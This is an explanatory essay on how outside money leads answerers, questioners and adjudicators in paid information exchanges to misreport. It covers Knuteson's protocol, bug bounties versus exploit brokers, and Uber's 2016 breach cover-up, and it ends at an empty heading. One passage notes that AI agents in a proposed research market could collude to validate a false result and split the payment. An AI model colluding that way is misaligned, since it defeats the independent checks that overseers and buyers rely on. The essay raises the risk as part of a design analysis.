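# Outside money in paid information exchanges: how it makes answerers lie and questioners misreport, and how protocols contain it

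## Incentives inside and outside a paid exchange

In a paid information exchange, one party pays another to report something. For example, a software company may pay strangers to report flaws in its code, or a betting market may pay people to declare who won. Economists study these exchanges with game theory, the analysis of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Much of their work concerns how to pay people so that they earn more by telling the truth than by lying. But the same people may also own shares, hold bets or take payments that depend on what they report, and the designer of the exchange controls none of that money.

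A boatyard needs to know which of two hull coatings will last five years in salt water, and a chemist it has never dealt with offers an answer for a fee. The boatyard cannot judge the answer before paying, because a chemist who reveals it has nothing left to sell, or on delivery, because the hulls have to sit in the sea first. *Blunt Honesty, Incentives, and Knowledge Exchange* (Knuteson, 2016) starts from the same difficulty and divides the work among three parties. The questioner (the boatyard) pays for the information and, in some protocols, later reports whether it was correct. The answerer (the chemist) supplies the information and gains or loses money by it. The adjudicator (perhaps a testing laboratory) decides whether the answer was correct or approves someone else's report of whether it was.

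An internal incentive is money that a participant gains or loses under the exchange's own rules, such as the chemist's fee, or a deposit she forfeits if the coating peels. An external incentive is money that a participant gains or loses outside those rules because of what someone reports in the exchange. Knuteson concedes in a footnote that questioners can have external incentives too, which may lead them to lie about whether an answer was right. Reputation, ideology and embarrassment also sway what people report, but no contract specifies their size, so the arithmetic below leaves them out.

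### When a lie pays

Suppose that a detected lie costs the answerer an amount m inside the exchange, counting everything she loses when the adjudicator catches her, both the deposit and the fee she would have kept. The adjudicator detects the lie with probability d. Outside the exchange the lie earns her g, whether or not anyone detects it. Lying then pays when

g > d × m.

With m = $100 and d = 0.5, a lie costs the answerer $50 on average. If lying would earn her $40 from outside the exchange, she does better by telling the truth. If it would earn her $60, she gains $10 on average by lying. If she has nothing to gain outside, almost any penalty is enough to deter her, even a 1 percent chance of losing a dollar.

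The inequality comes from the economics of crime. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, write it as g > pf, where g is the offender's gain, f is the fine and p is the chance of having to pay it. They trace the underlying idea to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its formal treatment to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the authority sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, and accepts that people whose gain exceeds the harm will go ahead. A buyer of information usually wants no lies at all, so she has to set the penalty by the liar's gain. This is harder, because she can estimate her own harm but can't easily see what the liar makes in an outside brokerage account.

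The $50 threshold falls to $40 if the adjudicator wrongly penalises one honest answer in ten, because honesty then costs $10 on average. Risk aversion raises the threshold, since a person who dislikes gambles will want more than $50 before accepting an even chance of losing $100. Polinsky and Shavell point out that behaviour depends on perceived probabilities and penalties, so the d and m that matter are the answerer's own estimates. If an adjudicator catches half of all lies but answerers think it catches a tenth, the $100 penalty deters only those with less than $10 to gain.

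Outside money can also buy an adjudicator's verdict. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of markets in which software agents buy and sell tasks, calculates the price for a panel. Suppose that payment requires t approvals, that each approver has posted a bond b, and that a false approval forfeits the bond with probability q. A briber must then expect to cover t × q × b in forfeited bonds, so a bond above g/(tq) deters an attack worth g. With three approvers, $100 bonds and a 50% chance of a penalty, the verdict costs at least $150. An approver who has posted no bond costs less, at most what she expects to earn from future work. For a newly created identity that can be close to nothing, however large the payment that depends on her approval. The weak term in the formula is q. Sun and colleagues warn that a larger bond does not by itself establish any chance of a penalty, and where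 the task is a matter of judgement there may be no evidence on which to punish anyone. If nobody can ever show that a verdict is false, q is zero and a larger bond does not raise the expected cost of buying it.

### Where outside money comes from

Some answerers have a stake in the outcome without being bribed. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) gives the example of a city that asks climate scientists about the risk of a severe storm before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. A scientist who owns property that the barriers would devalue has a reason to understate the risk.

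A bribe is an external incentive that someone offers in order to profit from a false report. In the flood example, a construction company pays a scientist to overstate the risk. The company will not pay more than it expects to gain from the lie, and a scientist who thinks only of money will refuse anything below d × m. With the numbers above, a company that would gain $45 from the lie cannot profitably offer enough for the scientist to accept.

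Wüthrich and colleagues prove that when experts have stakes of their own, no finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision unless the decision ignores the experts altogether. Against a rational briber, a large enough budget can. Experts with their own stakes are harder to contain because they report a probability, which they can shade slightly. Under the usual payment rules for forecasts, the first small step away from the truth reduces the expert's expected payment by almost nothing, while the outside gain grows in proportion to the step, so a little shading is always profitable. The test g > d × m, under which a big enough penalty stops any given lie, fits lies of a fixed size, such as naming coating A when the chemist believes in coating B. The briber in their model is easier to deter because the bribe is a share of the whole sum that the city spends, so raising that sum even slightly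 means paying on all of it.

An outside stake can also arise because other people rely on the exchange's answers. If the exchange publishes them and other boatyards start to order by them, the chemist can buy shares in a coating maker and then recommend its product. Online reviews create a similar incentive because shoppers rely on them. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) cites reports of authors who posted fake reviews on Amazon to promote their own books or disparage competing titles. This kind of stake grows with the audience, so a deposit that is ample when one boatyard reads the answers may be far too small when a thousand do.

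### What a proof of honesty leaves out

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy. Jurca and Faltings call a payment scheme incentive-compatible when honest reporting is an equilibrium, so nobody gains by lying while the others tell the truth.

They illustrate this guarantee with Alice, who has hired a plumber called Bob. A review site offers to pay for her opinion of him, but only if her report matches another customer's. She gets $1.54 if both reports are positive and $2.62 if both are negative. Good plumbers satisfy 90 percent of their customers and bad ones 15 percent, and Alice began by thinking it 80 percent likely that Bob was good. If Bob does the job well, she puts the chance that the other customer was also satisfied at 87 percent. An honest positive report then earns her 0.87 × $1.54, or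 $1.34, on average, and a false negative one earns 0.13 × $2.62, or $0.34. If Bob does the job badly, an honest report earns $1.60 on average and a false positive one $0.60. In both cases she expects to earn a dollar more by being honest, even though nobody checks Bob's work.

That dollar is the margin for truth-telling, or how much more the rules pay on average for an honest report than for the best lie. It corresponds to d × m in the simpler test. The scheme is incentive-compatible, but Bob can still break it by tipping a reviewer two dollars to lie. Jurca and Faltings let the designer set the margin high enough to offset whatever a reporter might gain from lying, but larger margins require larger payments. For a margin of $50, the site would have to offer $77 and $131, and an honest reviewer would collect about $70 per report, compared with about $1.40 in the original version. The site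 has to spend that much because review sites can seldom fine anyone. Where the rules allow a deposit, the threat of losing it costs the designer little as long as people stay honest.

Most proofs that honesty is optimal assume that the outside gain, g, is zero. These proofs compare payments specified in the rules, which do not include g. The designer cannot observe g, and no fixed payment schedule can outweigh every value it might take. A theorem therefore needs to assume either that g is zero or that its size is limited.

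Statisticians who paid experts for probabilities encountered the same assumption decades ago. Bruno de Finetti had argued that if the payments are small enough, one can ignore how an expert's attitude to risk affects her answers. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that the rest of the expert's fortune must also be independent of the event she is forecasting. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, discuss this requirement as the no-stakes condition.

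A city might pay a homeowner to forecast a flood under a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that gives a forecaster with no outside stake the highest expected pay for stating her true belief. Her forecast affects neither flood defences nor prices, but a dollar is worth more to her after a flood has ruined her house. If it is worth twice as much, and she believes the chance of a flood is 20 percent, she does best to report 33 percent, because the higher figure shifts her pay towards the case in which she needs it more. Making the payments smaller does not remove this distortion. It would vanish if she valued every dollar equally, as Kadane and colleagues show. A stake in the event is therefore less dangerous than a stake in the report's effects, which gives even risk-neutral people a reason to misreport.

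Equilibrium also fails to rule out joint deviations, which matters when someone has enough outside money to buy several reporters at once. In the plumber example, if all the customers called every job bad, each would collect $2.62, well above the average for honest reporting. Jurca and Faltings construct payments that resist several kinds of collusion, but they observe that no scheme can work if all the reporters collude and can pay one another.

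### What a designer can change

Raising m can offset a large g, but Polinsky and Shavell point out that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns. If the adjudicator catches only one lie in twenty, deterring a $50 gain takes a $1,000 penalty. An answerer who owns only $200 can lose no more than that, which at the same detection rate deters gains of up to $10. Large deposits also keep out honest people who can't afford them.

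Better detection also deters lying. If the adjudicator catches one lie in four, a $200 penalty is enough to deter a lie that gains the answerer $50. Since detection costs money and fines cost little, Polinsky and Shavell conclude that for risk-neutral people the cheapest policy combines the highest possible fine with a low chance of detection. This policy suits an information exchange poorly if its adjudicator makes mistakes, because it will sometimes ruin an honest answerer, and others will see this and stay away.

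A designer can also try to reduce g. The boatyard could require the chemist to hold no shares in either coating maker, or it could keep her answer private so that no other yard bases orders on it. But privacy fails if the answer leaks, and a ban on shareholdings requires someone to check her accounts, so the designer still has to detect violations.

Weakening the link between one report and the result lowers g without anyone having to look into the answerer's affairs. If the boatyard averages ten chemists' scores for each coating, one liar moves the result by a tenth as much as she could alone, and an outside gain of $60 falls to roughly $6. In the flood example, Wüthrich and colleagues find that the distortion shrinks as the number of experts rises, if the budget and the experts' combined outside stake stay fixed. It also shrinks if the city makes its spending less responsive to the forecasts,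 though the city then gets less use out of what the experts know. Splitting the same budget among more experts pays each one less, which gives each less reason to study the question carefully.

The remaining option is to change who pays. An inspector hired by the seller hopes to be hired again, and a harsh report puts that at risk. If the buyer, or a fund that all sellers pay into, hires the inspector instead, getting more work no longer depends on pleasing the seller under inspection. The new payer may also prefer a particular result. A buyer who wants a lower price, for instance, would be glad to hear of defects.

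## A question-and-answer exchange between anonymous strangers

In the exchange that Knuteson proposed, the buyer reports whether the answer she bought was correct. She pays the same price whatever she reports, because a buyer who could get a refund by calling an answer wrong would tend to do so. The fixed price removes that incentive, but it also leaves her with no financial reason to report truthfully.

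She has to judge the answer after the sale because the seller, like the boatyard's chemist, cannot reveal it first and still have something to sell. Arrow (1962) described this difficulty, which economists now call Arrow's information paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Once a buyer knows what the information is worth, "he has in effect acquired it without cost". In Knuteson's example, one scientist has discovered an unpublished property of a molecule. Another, who has spent years looking for a cure for a rare disease, would gladly pay $100,000 to learn it, but only with some assurance that the information is accurate and useful.

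*Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a further problem with selling information unseen. Buyers who cannot tell good information from bad will offer only an average price. The people with the best information then leave the market, the average quality falls, and buyers offer even less.

Knuteson deals with this in two ways. Before any information changes hands, the two sides agree on the question and on what kind of answer will count. If they agree on "a molecule, fully specified in its structure", a hint that the molecule resembles something in insect excrement would not count, even if it were true. The seller then stakes money on being right, so someone with nothing useful to sell expects to lose money by entering.

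### Who pays what

Knuteson calls the questioner Q, the answerer A and the adjudicator X. The adjudicator also brokers the deal and is the only one who needs to know the others' identities. All three agree on a date by which the questioner must report whether the answer was right.

The questioner gives the adjudicator $100 for the answer and a $100 deposit. The answerer gives the adjudicator the answer and a $50 stake. The adjudicator checks that the answer is of the agreed kind, passes it on and keeps $50 as a fee. The questioner then tries the answer and sends the adjudicator a verdict, with evidence that must be convincing beyond reasonable doubt. The adjudicator cannot test the answer and judges only this evidence. Any money that none of the three may keep goes to a charity they agreed on at the start.

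| Outcome by the agreed date | Questioner | Answerer | Adjudicator | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioner reports the answer right, with sufficient evidence | −$100 | +$50 | +$50 | $0 |
| Questioner reports the answer wrong, with sufficient evidence | −$100 | −$50 | +$50 | +$100 |
| No report, or insufficient evidence | −$200 | $0 | +$50 | +$150 |

The questioner keeps the answer in all three cases. If she never reports, the answerer gets his stake back but earns nothing, even if he was right.

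### What a false answer costs

If the questioner reports accurately, an answerer who knows the right answer but gives a wrong one loses $50 instead of gaining $50, so the lie costs him $100. If she lets the deadline pass without reporting, he gets his stake back whatever he told her, so the expected cost of lying falls in proportion to the chance that she stays silent. With a 30 percent chance of silence, it is $70.

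His uncertainty further reduces the cost of corrupting him. Suppose he thinks one molecule has a 70 percent chance of being right and another, made by a company in which he owns shares, has a 20 percent chance. Naming the first earns him $20 on average and naming the second loses him $30, so an outside gain of just over $50 is enough to change his answer. Hard questions tend to leave even good experts unsure, so it takes less money to corrupt them.

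Someone who doesn't know the answer loses only his $50 stake by planting a falsehood, because he would otherwise have stayed out and earned nothing. With $50 to win and $50 to lose, answering is worthwhile at anything above an even chance of being right, though Knuteson writes that an answerer will enter only if "pretty sure" of being right. To keep out everyone less than 80 percent sure, the exchange would have to demand a $200 stake against the $50 reward, which would also raise the cost of planting a falsehood to $200.

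The sums at stake in the protocol grow with the price of the question, but the outside gains may grow too. Knuteson (2016), in *The Solution to Science's Replication Crisis*, imagines a drug company that spends a year and a million dollars following up an academic's mistaken finding. He suggests that the company could first spend ten days and $10,000 asking questions on an exchange. A competitor might then want to supply false answers. Scaled up to a $10,000 question, the protocol would charge an ignorant liar $5,000, which is little to pay for making a rival waste a year.

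### A verdict that is free to change

The questioner pays $100 whether she reports that the answer is right or wrong. If she reports nothing, she also forfeits her $100 deposit, so she has a strong reason to report something, provided that collecting the evidence costs less than $100. But the deposit gives her no reason to report accurately, because her margin for truth-telling is zero before the adjudicator looks at the evidence.

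Knuteson says that the questioner has "no economic incentive" to lie about the answer, but in a footnote he limits the term to monetary incentives within the protocol. He adds that "very real economic incentives external to this protocol" may lead the answerer "to provide an intentionally incorrect answer" and the questioner "to lie about the accuracy of the answer(s) received". He says the protocol "attempts to mitigate these external economic incentives" but "does not eliminate them". He does not mention the adjudicator in the footnote.

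A modest outside interest is enough to make an otherwise indifferent questioner misreport. She may work for a company and not want to tell her manager that she wasted its money. She may hold shares in the maker of the molecule, or resent the answerer. Companies that buy reports of security flaws can face a similar temptation to misdescribe what they bought.

Only the adjudicator's check of the evidence can stop her from reporting falsely. If the adjudicator rejects 30 percent of false reports and 5 percent of true ones, a false report adds 25 percentage points to her chance of losing the $100 deposit. Her margin is then $25, plus the extra trouble of faking the evidence. This assumes she gets only one attempt. Under Knuteson's rules, she loses the deposit only if the date passes without sufficient evidence. The rules do not bar a second try, so if her fake report fails early, she may still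 have time to send an honest one.

Knuteson identifies one case in which the protocol's own money encourages lying. A questioner who cannot work out whether the answer was right stands to lose her deposit unless she makes up a verdict. He relies on the adjudicator to catch her. Since either verdict would save her the same $100, any small outside interest can determine which one she makes up.

Honest reporting is a game-theoretic equilibrium, but so are other patterns of reporting. If questioners called every answer wrong, they would pay no more than honest ones, and answerers would stop taking part. If questioners called every answer right, anyone could collect $50 for a guess. The payments to the questioner do not favour honesty over either habit.

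The adjudicator's position is similar. It keeps $50 whatever it decides, so the protocol gives it no reason to favour one side or to read the evidence carefully. Both sides may have reason to pay it more. A questioner with a false report would pay up to $100 to have it accepted. An answerer facing a true report that he was wrong would pay up to $50 to have it rejected, since he would then recover his stake.

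Knuteson relies on the adjudicator's interest in future business to discourage corrupt decisions. Auditors working for fixed fees have the same interest. If the adjudicator expects to earn $10,000 from later deals, and one corrupt decision has a 5 percent chance of becoming known and ending the business, selling that decision costs it $500 on average. That is more than it could gain from corruption within a $100 deal, but an outsider with a few thousand dollars at stake could offer more. Anonymity also makes exposure less likely, because the questioner and the answerer cannot easily compare what the adjudicator told each of them.

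### Money that neither side may keep

Economists who study pay at work reached the same arrangement from a different direction. An employer often knows better than any outsider whether an employee has done well, but will be tempted to write bad reviews if they save money. If all the money stays between the two, the employer gains whatever the employee loses from a bad review. The employer is then neutral only if the employee's pay is the same either way, which removes the employee's reason to work hard. Lang (2023), in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*, credits MacLeod with one of the formal proofs that no contract of this kind can produce an honest private evaluation.

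MacLeod's remedy, in *Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation* (2003), is to give some of the money to a third party. As Bester and Münster explain in *Subjective Evaluation versus Public Information* (2013), the employer commits to paying the same total after any review, but after a bad one the employee receives only part of it and the third party gets the rest. In Knuteson's exchange, the questioner is in the employer's position and the charity is the third party.

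The questioner's indifference is therefore hard to remove. Her payments depend only on what she reports, so if "right" cost her even a dollar less than "wrong", she would call every answer right to save the dollar. As long as her payments work this way, she can always report honestly without paying extra only if both verdicts cost her the same.

Bester and Münster avoid the tie by replacing the payment to a third party with dismissal. An employer loses more by dismissing someone who has done good work than someone who has done bad work, so a false bad review hurts the employer more than a true one. A patented molecule might allow something similar. Suppose the questioner gets her $100 back if she reports that the molecule does not work, but must then give up the right to use it. If it works and is worth $400 to her, lying gets her $100 back but loses her $400. If it does not work, she gets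 $100 back by saying so. She does better by being honest in both cases, without any need for a charity.

This is impossible with bare knowledge, because the questioner cannot give back an answer once she knows it, which is Arrow's difficulty again. *Conditional Recall* considers a buyer who could forget what she had inspected. Such a buyer could also return a rejected answer.

The charity has to be independent of all three parties. Knuteson allows the "charity" to be anyone other than them, but a party might control the recipient through a relative or a company. The next table shows what each party would receive in total, including the charity's payment, if it secretly owned the charity.

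| Secret owner of the charity | Reported right | Reported wrong | No acceptable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioner | −$100 | $0 | −$50 |
| Adjudicator | +$50 | +$150 | +$200 |
| Answerer | +$50 | +$50 | +$150 |

A questioner who owned the charity would get her answer free by reporting that the answer was wrong. Even if she let the deadline pass without fooling the adjudicator, she would be $50 better off than if she had honestly reported that the answer was right. An adjudicator who owned the charity would make the most money by rejecting all evidence, true or false. An answerer who owned it could not lose money on a bad answer. The adjudicator knows who the questioner and the answerer are, so it can investigate them, but Knuteson assigns nobody to investigate the adjudicator.

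Partial benefits work the same way on a smaller scale. ClearCoin, a bitcoin escrow service run by the software developer Gavin Andresen, tried a version of the device. A buyer deposited coins, and if she did not release them to the seller, they went to a charity. When he announced the feature, Andresen (2011) noted that either party would have a "weak incentive" to cheat if they would rather the charity had the coins. He also proposed to publish the transaction's identifier so users could more easily check that ClearCoin was not taking the money.

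One user asked for a receipt to claim the forfeited coins as a charitable contribution, and Andresen called it a "great idea". In Knuteson's protocol, a questioner who could deduct the charity's $100 at a 30 percent tax rate would gain $30 by calling a right answer wrong. That is more than the $25 margin calculated above for the evidence check.

In June 2011 Andresen also reported that a charity had complained about being listed. He wrote that he hadn't foreseen customers asking a charity to return coins they had supposedly donated. He dropped every charity except the Bitcoin Faucet for new escrows. The service has since closed to new escrows, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *ClearCoin*. Andresen's posts don't give a count of how often coins went to charity, so we can't tell from them how common these problems were. Bester and Münster found that payments to third parties were rare in practice.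 Their example is baseball teams that fine players and give the money to charity.

The two sides can also gain by keeping the money from the charity. If the answer was wrong, the questioner could report it as right, and the answerer could then pay her $50 from what he gets back. She would lose $50 instead of $100, and he would break even instead of losing $50. Lang points out that any payment to an outsider gives both parties this reason to renegotiate, and that the employer will foresee this and misreport.

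Satoshi, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, considered such a bargain and was not much worried by it. *Escrow* outlines his scheme, in which a buyer who feels cheated can withhold payment from the seller forever but cannot take it back. Satoshi wrote that an economist would expect a fraudulent seller to offer "release the money and I'll give you half of it back". He thought most people would refuse on principle when the sums were modest, since nobody would trust a thief to return half. Others in the discussion objected that the scheme did nothing to prevent revenge. That objection also applies to Knuteson's questioner, who can give a false verdict that costs an answerer $100 and costs her nothing if the adjudicator believes her.

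Lang's own solution needs no outsider. After a bad review, the employee's pay becomes a gamble, which costs a risk-neutral employer the same on average but is worth less to an employee who dislikes risk. No money is forfeited, so nobody has to divide it or vet a charity. In an exchange, though, the gamble would do little to deter an answerer whose rich backers did not mind the risk.

### What anonymity hides

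Knuteson wants the parties to be anonymous so that the questioner can ask without looking ignorant and the answerer can be blunt without giving offence. Anonymity also obstructs bribery. A company that wants a false verdict on its molecule does not know whom to pay, and an answerer willing to split his winnings with the questioner cannot find him. The answerer could try to slip contact details into the answer, but the adjudicator reads it first and can reject anything outside the agreed form.

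The same secrecy prevents the questioner from learning about conflicts of interest. If she knew that the answerer owned shares in the company whose molecule he recommended, she could discount the advice or ask someone else. She also cannot tell whether three matching answers came from three experts or from one person using three accounts. Anonymity does not stop an outsider who already has a stake in the answer, because he does not need to be introduced to anyone.

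Disclosing an advisor's motives can discourage him from gathering information. *Advisors with Hidden Motives (2021)* models a seller who knows which products earn him most and decides what to tell a buyer about their value. The more likely the buyer is to learn his motives, the less he gains by steering her, and so the less he does to find out what the products are worth. Under full transparency he learns as little as he can. Hidden motives still may not leave the buyer better informed, because a seller who knows more may also conceal more. The result applies only partly to Knuteson's exchange, where earning $50 for a correct answer gives the answerer a reason to study the question even if his shareholdings are public.

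The adjudicator could collect declarations of interest and pass them on without names. A note such as "this answerer owns shares in the manufacturer" would give the questioner most of what she needs. But the adjudicator would then be responsible for checking brokerage accounts, and in a small field the note might identify the answerer. Knuteson's published rules don't include this step.

The answerer has no say in the verdict. Letting him submit his own account of the answer might expose some false reports, but it would also give him another chance to mislead. MacLeod and Tan (2016) found in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* that contracts become significantly more complex when an expert's own information affects her pay, as with physicians and financial advisers.

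### A test agreed in advance

Knuteson offers a simpler version for questions that the adjudicator can settle by following a procedure. The questioner proposes the procedure, all three agree to it, and the adjudicator runs it on the answer. The questioner no longer has to report anything, so she gets her deposit back at once. If the answer passes, she pays $100 and the answerer gains $50, as before. If it fails, she gets all her money back and the answerer loses $50, which covers the adjudicator's fee and leaves nothing for charity.

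The questioner now saves $100 when the answer fails. This does no harm as long as she has no influence over the result, and the answerer can refuse a test that looks designed to fail him. But she would pay the adjudicator up to $100 for a false failure, and the answerer would pay up to $100 for a false pass. The adjudicator still earns a fixed fee and now decides the outcome alone.

A published procedure makes a corrupt result easier to expose because someone else can repeat the test. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a market for research by AI systems based on this idea. Some of the payment for a finding stays in escrow until an independent facility reproduces the experiment. The paper also warns that the AI agent making the claim and the one checking it could agree to validate a false result and split the money, so a second test helps only if the seller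 cannot buy that result too.

The agreed test may also be easier to satisfy than the questioner's real need. A molecule might bind to the right target in a dish and still be useless as a drug. An answerer with an outside reason to promote it can collect his $50 without breaking the rules, and the questioner has no later chance to object.

Even an imperfect test, used occasionally, would give the questioner in the main protocol something to lose by lying. Bester and Münster show that a noisy public signal makes it easier to get honest evaluations from an employer, even if the employee's pay does not depend on the signal. Suppose the adjudicator retests one answer in five, using a test that is right 90 percent of the time, and confiscates the questioner's deposit if the result contradicts her report. An honest questioner would lose $2 on average and a lying one $18. That $16 margin is small,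 but it does not depend on the adjudicator's ability to recognise fake evidence. The confiscated deposits would still have to go to someone else, because otherwise the adjudicator would profit from finding contradictions.

### What became of Kn-X

Knuteson also pursued the design commercially. His February 2016 paper describes Kn-X, a for-profit knowledge exchange, as a platform for "exploring, refining, and testing an extended version of this protocol", with a patent pending. It does not describe the extension. In September 2016 he wrote that Kn-X had implemented the published protocol, and predicted that scientists with valuable findings would come to sell them there instead of giving them away in journals.

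Knuteson later wrote about the stock market. He argues in *Information, Impact, Ignorance, Illegality, Investing, and Inequality* (2016) and *How to Increase Global Wealth Inequality for Fun and Profit* (2018) that a few large traders may have been pushing up share prices for decades. Neither paper mentions Kn-X. Web searches turn up no later account of the exchange, no description of the extended protocol, no sign that Knuteson obtained the patent, and no figures on how many questions Kn-X brokered or how often a questioner and an answerer disagreed about the result.

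## Companies that pay for reports of security flaws

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its products and report them privately. The researcher who finds a flaw is the answerer and the company is the questioner. The company tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it is real, new and serious, and pays accordingly. In most programmes the company is also the adjudicator. It saves money each time it rejects a report, whereas Knuteson's questioner pays the same whatever her verdict.

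The researcher has to describe the flaw before the company names a price, and she can't take the information back if the price is low. She has little to gain by inventing flaws, since the company's engineers will test what she sends. The outside money in this case comes from other buyers, who may pay more for the same true report.

### What brokers offer

Exploit brokers buy working attacks, known as exploits, and resell them to clients who want to use them, without telling the company whose product has the flaw. Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* collects brokers' published prices as of early 2026, including those of Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates.

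Bounties have risen too. In 2017, Microsoft offered up to $250,000 for flaws in Hyper-V, software that runs separate virtual computers on one machine. Google's record in 2022 was $605,000 for a chain of five Android flaws, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. *Apple doubles maximum bug bounty to $2M for zero-click RCEs* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Apple's top award is now $2 million and that bonuses can take a payment above $5 million.

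| Target | Bounty or prize | Crowdfense's list price |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by its owner | $2m from Apple, over $5m with bonuses | $5m–$7m |
| Android phone, with no action by its owner | $605,000, Google's record award in 2022 | $5m |
| Hyper-V | up to $250,000 under Microsoft's 2017 terms | $500,000 |
| Home router | $3,000–$25,000 at Pwn2Own, a contest run by Trend Micro | $50,000 |

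Some figures in the bounty column are maximum offers and others are sums paid, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, a researcher with a suitable iPhone exploit seems to give up at least $3 million by taking Apple's basic award.

A broker's list price is the most a seller can get, and the seller may wait a long time for the money. In 2016 the broker Exodus offered an initial payment and then quarterly payments for as long as the exploit worked, Security Affairs reported. If someone else reported the flaw a month after the sale, the seller would not receive the later payments. This arrangement also gives the seller a continuing interest in the flaw staying unfixed.

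A seller can receive much less than the headline price, as one criminal case shows. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, but he received $1.3 million. At the same proportion, a $5 million offer would pay about $1.6 million, which is less than Apple's top award. An honest seller might do better, because Williams was selling stolen goods in secret.

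Williams was convicted of selling trade secrets, so his prison sentence is not a fair measure of the legal risk to a researcher who sells her own discovery. But she can also face legal risk if the buyer is under sanctions. In 2023 Operation Zero, the broker that bought from Williams, advertised up to $20 million for phone exploits. The United States imposed sanctions on it in February 2026, as SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports. An American researcher who accepted such an offer from Operation Zero today would risk prosecution for the sale itself.

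The broker also buys the seller's silence, so the seller can't publish the work, take credit for it or collect a bounty on it as well. Trend Micro attributes the high prices to the flaw staying secret and usable as a weapon. Some researchers would refuse to sell to a spyware customer at any price. Brokers can also pay more than their published lists show. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero's chief executive said Crowdfense and another rival were probably paying more than they advertised, though he was defending his own unusually high offer.

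The researcher's choice also depends on the company's reputation for fair verdicts. If she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Apple will accept her report at the full $2 million, reporting the flaw is worth $1.8 million to her on average, more than the broker's $1.6 million. At 75 percent, it is worth $1.5 million, less than the broker's price. A company that rejects valid reports therefore makes its bounties worth less to researchers, even if it never changes the published amounts.

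Most researchers never face this choice, because there may be no broker to buy an ordinary flaw in one company's website. By January 2019 the top 25 companies on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for other firms, had paid $11.9 million for reports of more than 19,000 flaws, or roughly $630 each.

### Why a company might misjudge a report

A company's internal incentive is to avoid paying the bounty. It can call a valid report invalid, or call a serious flaw minor and pay less. It can also say that someone else reported the flaw first, which the researcher can't check because only the company sees other people's reports. Cheating her out of $630 makes little sense if she finds out, because the company risks losing her future reports.

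The external incentives can be far larger. A company that admits a flaw exposed customers' data may have to notify those customers and the authorities. It may also face lawsuits, a fall in its share price and bad press. None of these consequences depends on the size of the bounty.

A company that conceals a flaw also risks being sued. Shareholders sued Alphabet, Google's parent company, accusing it of fraudulently hiding a security glitch that had left private user data exposed. The U.S. Supreme Court let the case proceed, according to Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court spurns Google bid to avoid shareholder lawsuit* (2022). But shareholders can sue over concealment only after someone discovers it, while admitting a flaw hurts the company immediately. A manager who expects to leave within a year or two may care much more about the immediate harm.

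A company can save the bounty by rejecting a report or undervaluing it, but it may do better to accept the report and pay generously if that helps it avoid a duty to disclose a data breach. For example, a company has suffered a breach if a stranger has copied customer records, but it may appear to have nothing to disclose if it can describe the stranger as a researcher who found a flaw and took nothing. An outsider who looked only for companies that underpay would miss this kind of misreporting.

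### Uber's $100,000 payment

In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was investigating a 2014 data breach at Uber. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, testified to the FTC under oath on 4 November. Ten days later, hackers emailed him saying they had stolen a large amount of user data and wanted money to delete it. His staff soon confirmed the theft. It covered about 57 million users and 600,000 driver's licence numbers, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*.

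Uber's bug bounty programme had a nominal cap of $10,000. According to court documents quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the programme had never paid anything close to $100,000 and the hackers had made clear they expected a six-figure sum. Craig Clark, then a lawyer at Uber, testified that Sullivan asked him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" In December Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin without knowing their real names.

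In return for Uber's payment, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research. According to the appeal court's opinion, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the payment also bought a promise to delete the downloaded data. Yet the agreement stated that the hackers had not taken or stored any data. Clark testified that he told Sullivan this statement was wrong and that Sullivan said it would stay.

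Uber identified the hackers in January 2017 and had them sign the contract again under their real names. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about it but did not tell the general counsel. He also approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not.

The programme's rules should have prevented the payment. The sum was ten times the cap, and the hackers had used stolen credentials to enter private servers, which invited researchers do not do. But Uber could waive these rules because it was judging its own case. Nobody who stood to lose from a false verdict, such as the drivers or the FTC, had a say in it. In an ordinary dispute the researcher might have contradicted the company, but these hackers risked losing $100,000 and their freedom if the truth came out.

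The $90,000 above the cap worked as a bribe. Both sides gained from the false description, which harmed people outside the exchange. A larger bounty cannot prevent this form of collusion, because the questioner offers the money. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026) similarly argues that Sullivan had worked to "launder the ransom payment through the bug bounty program".

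The secret lasted about a year. Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in the autumn of 2017, and Sullivan told him about the incident but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach. He had less reason to hide it than the people in charge at the time, who would get most of the blame. The Department of Justice says that between the cover-up and the disclosure, the hackers also broke into Lynda.com, an online training company, and tried to ransom its data.

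### What concealment cost

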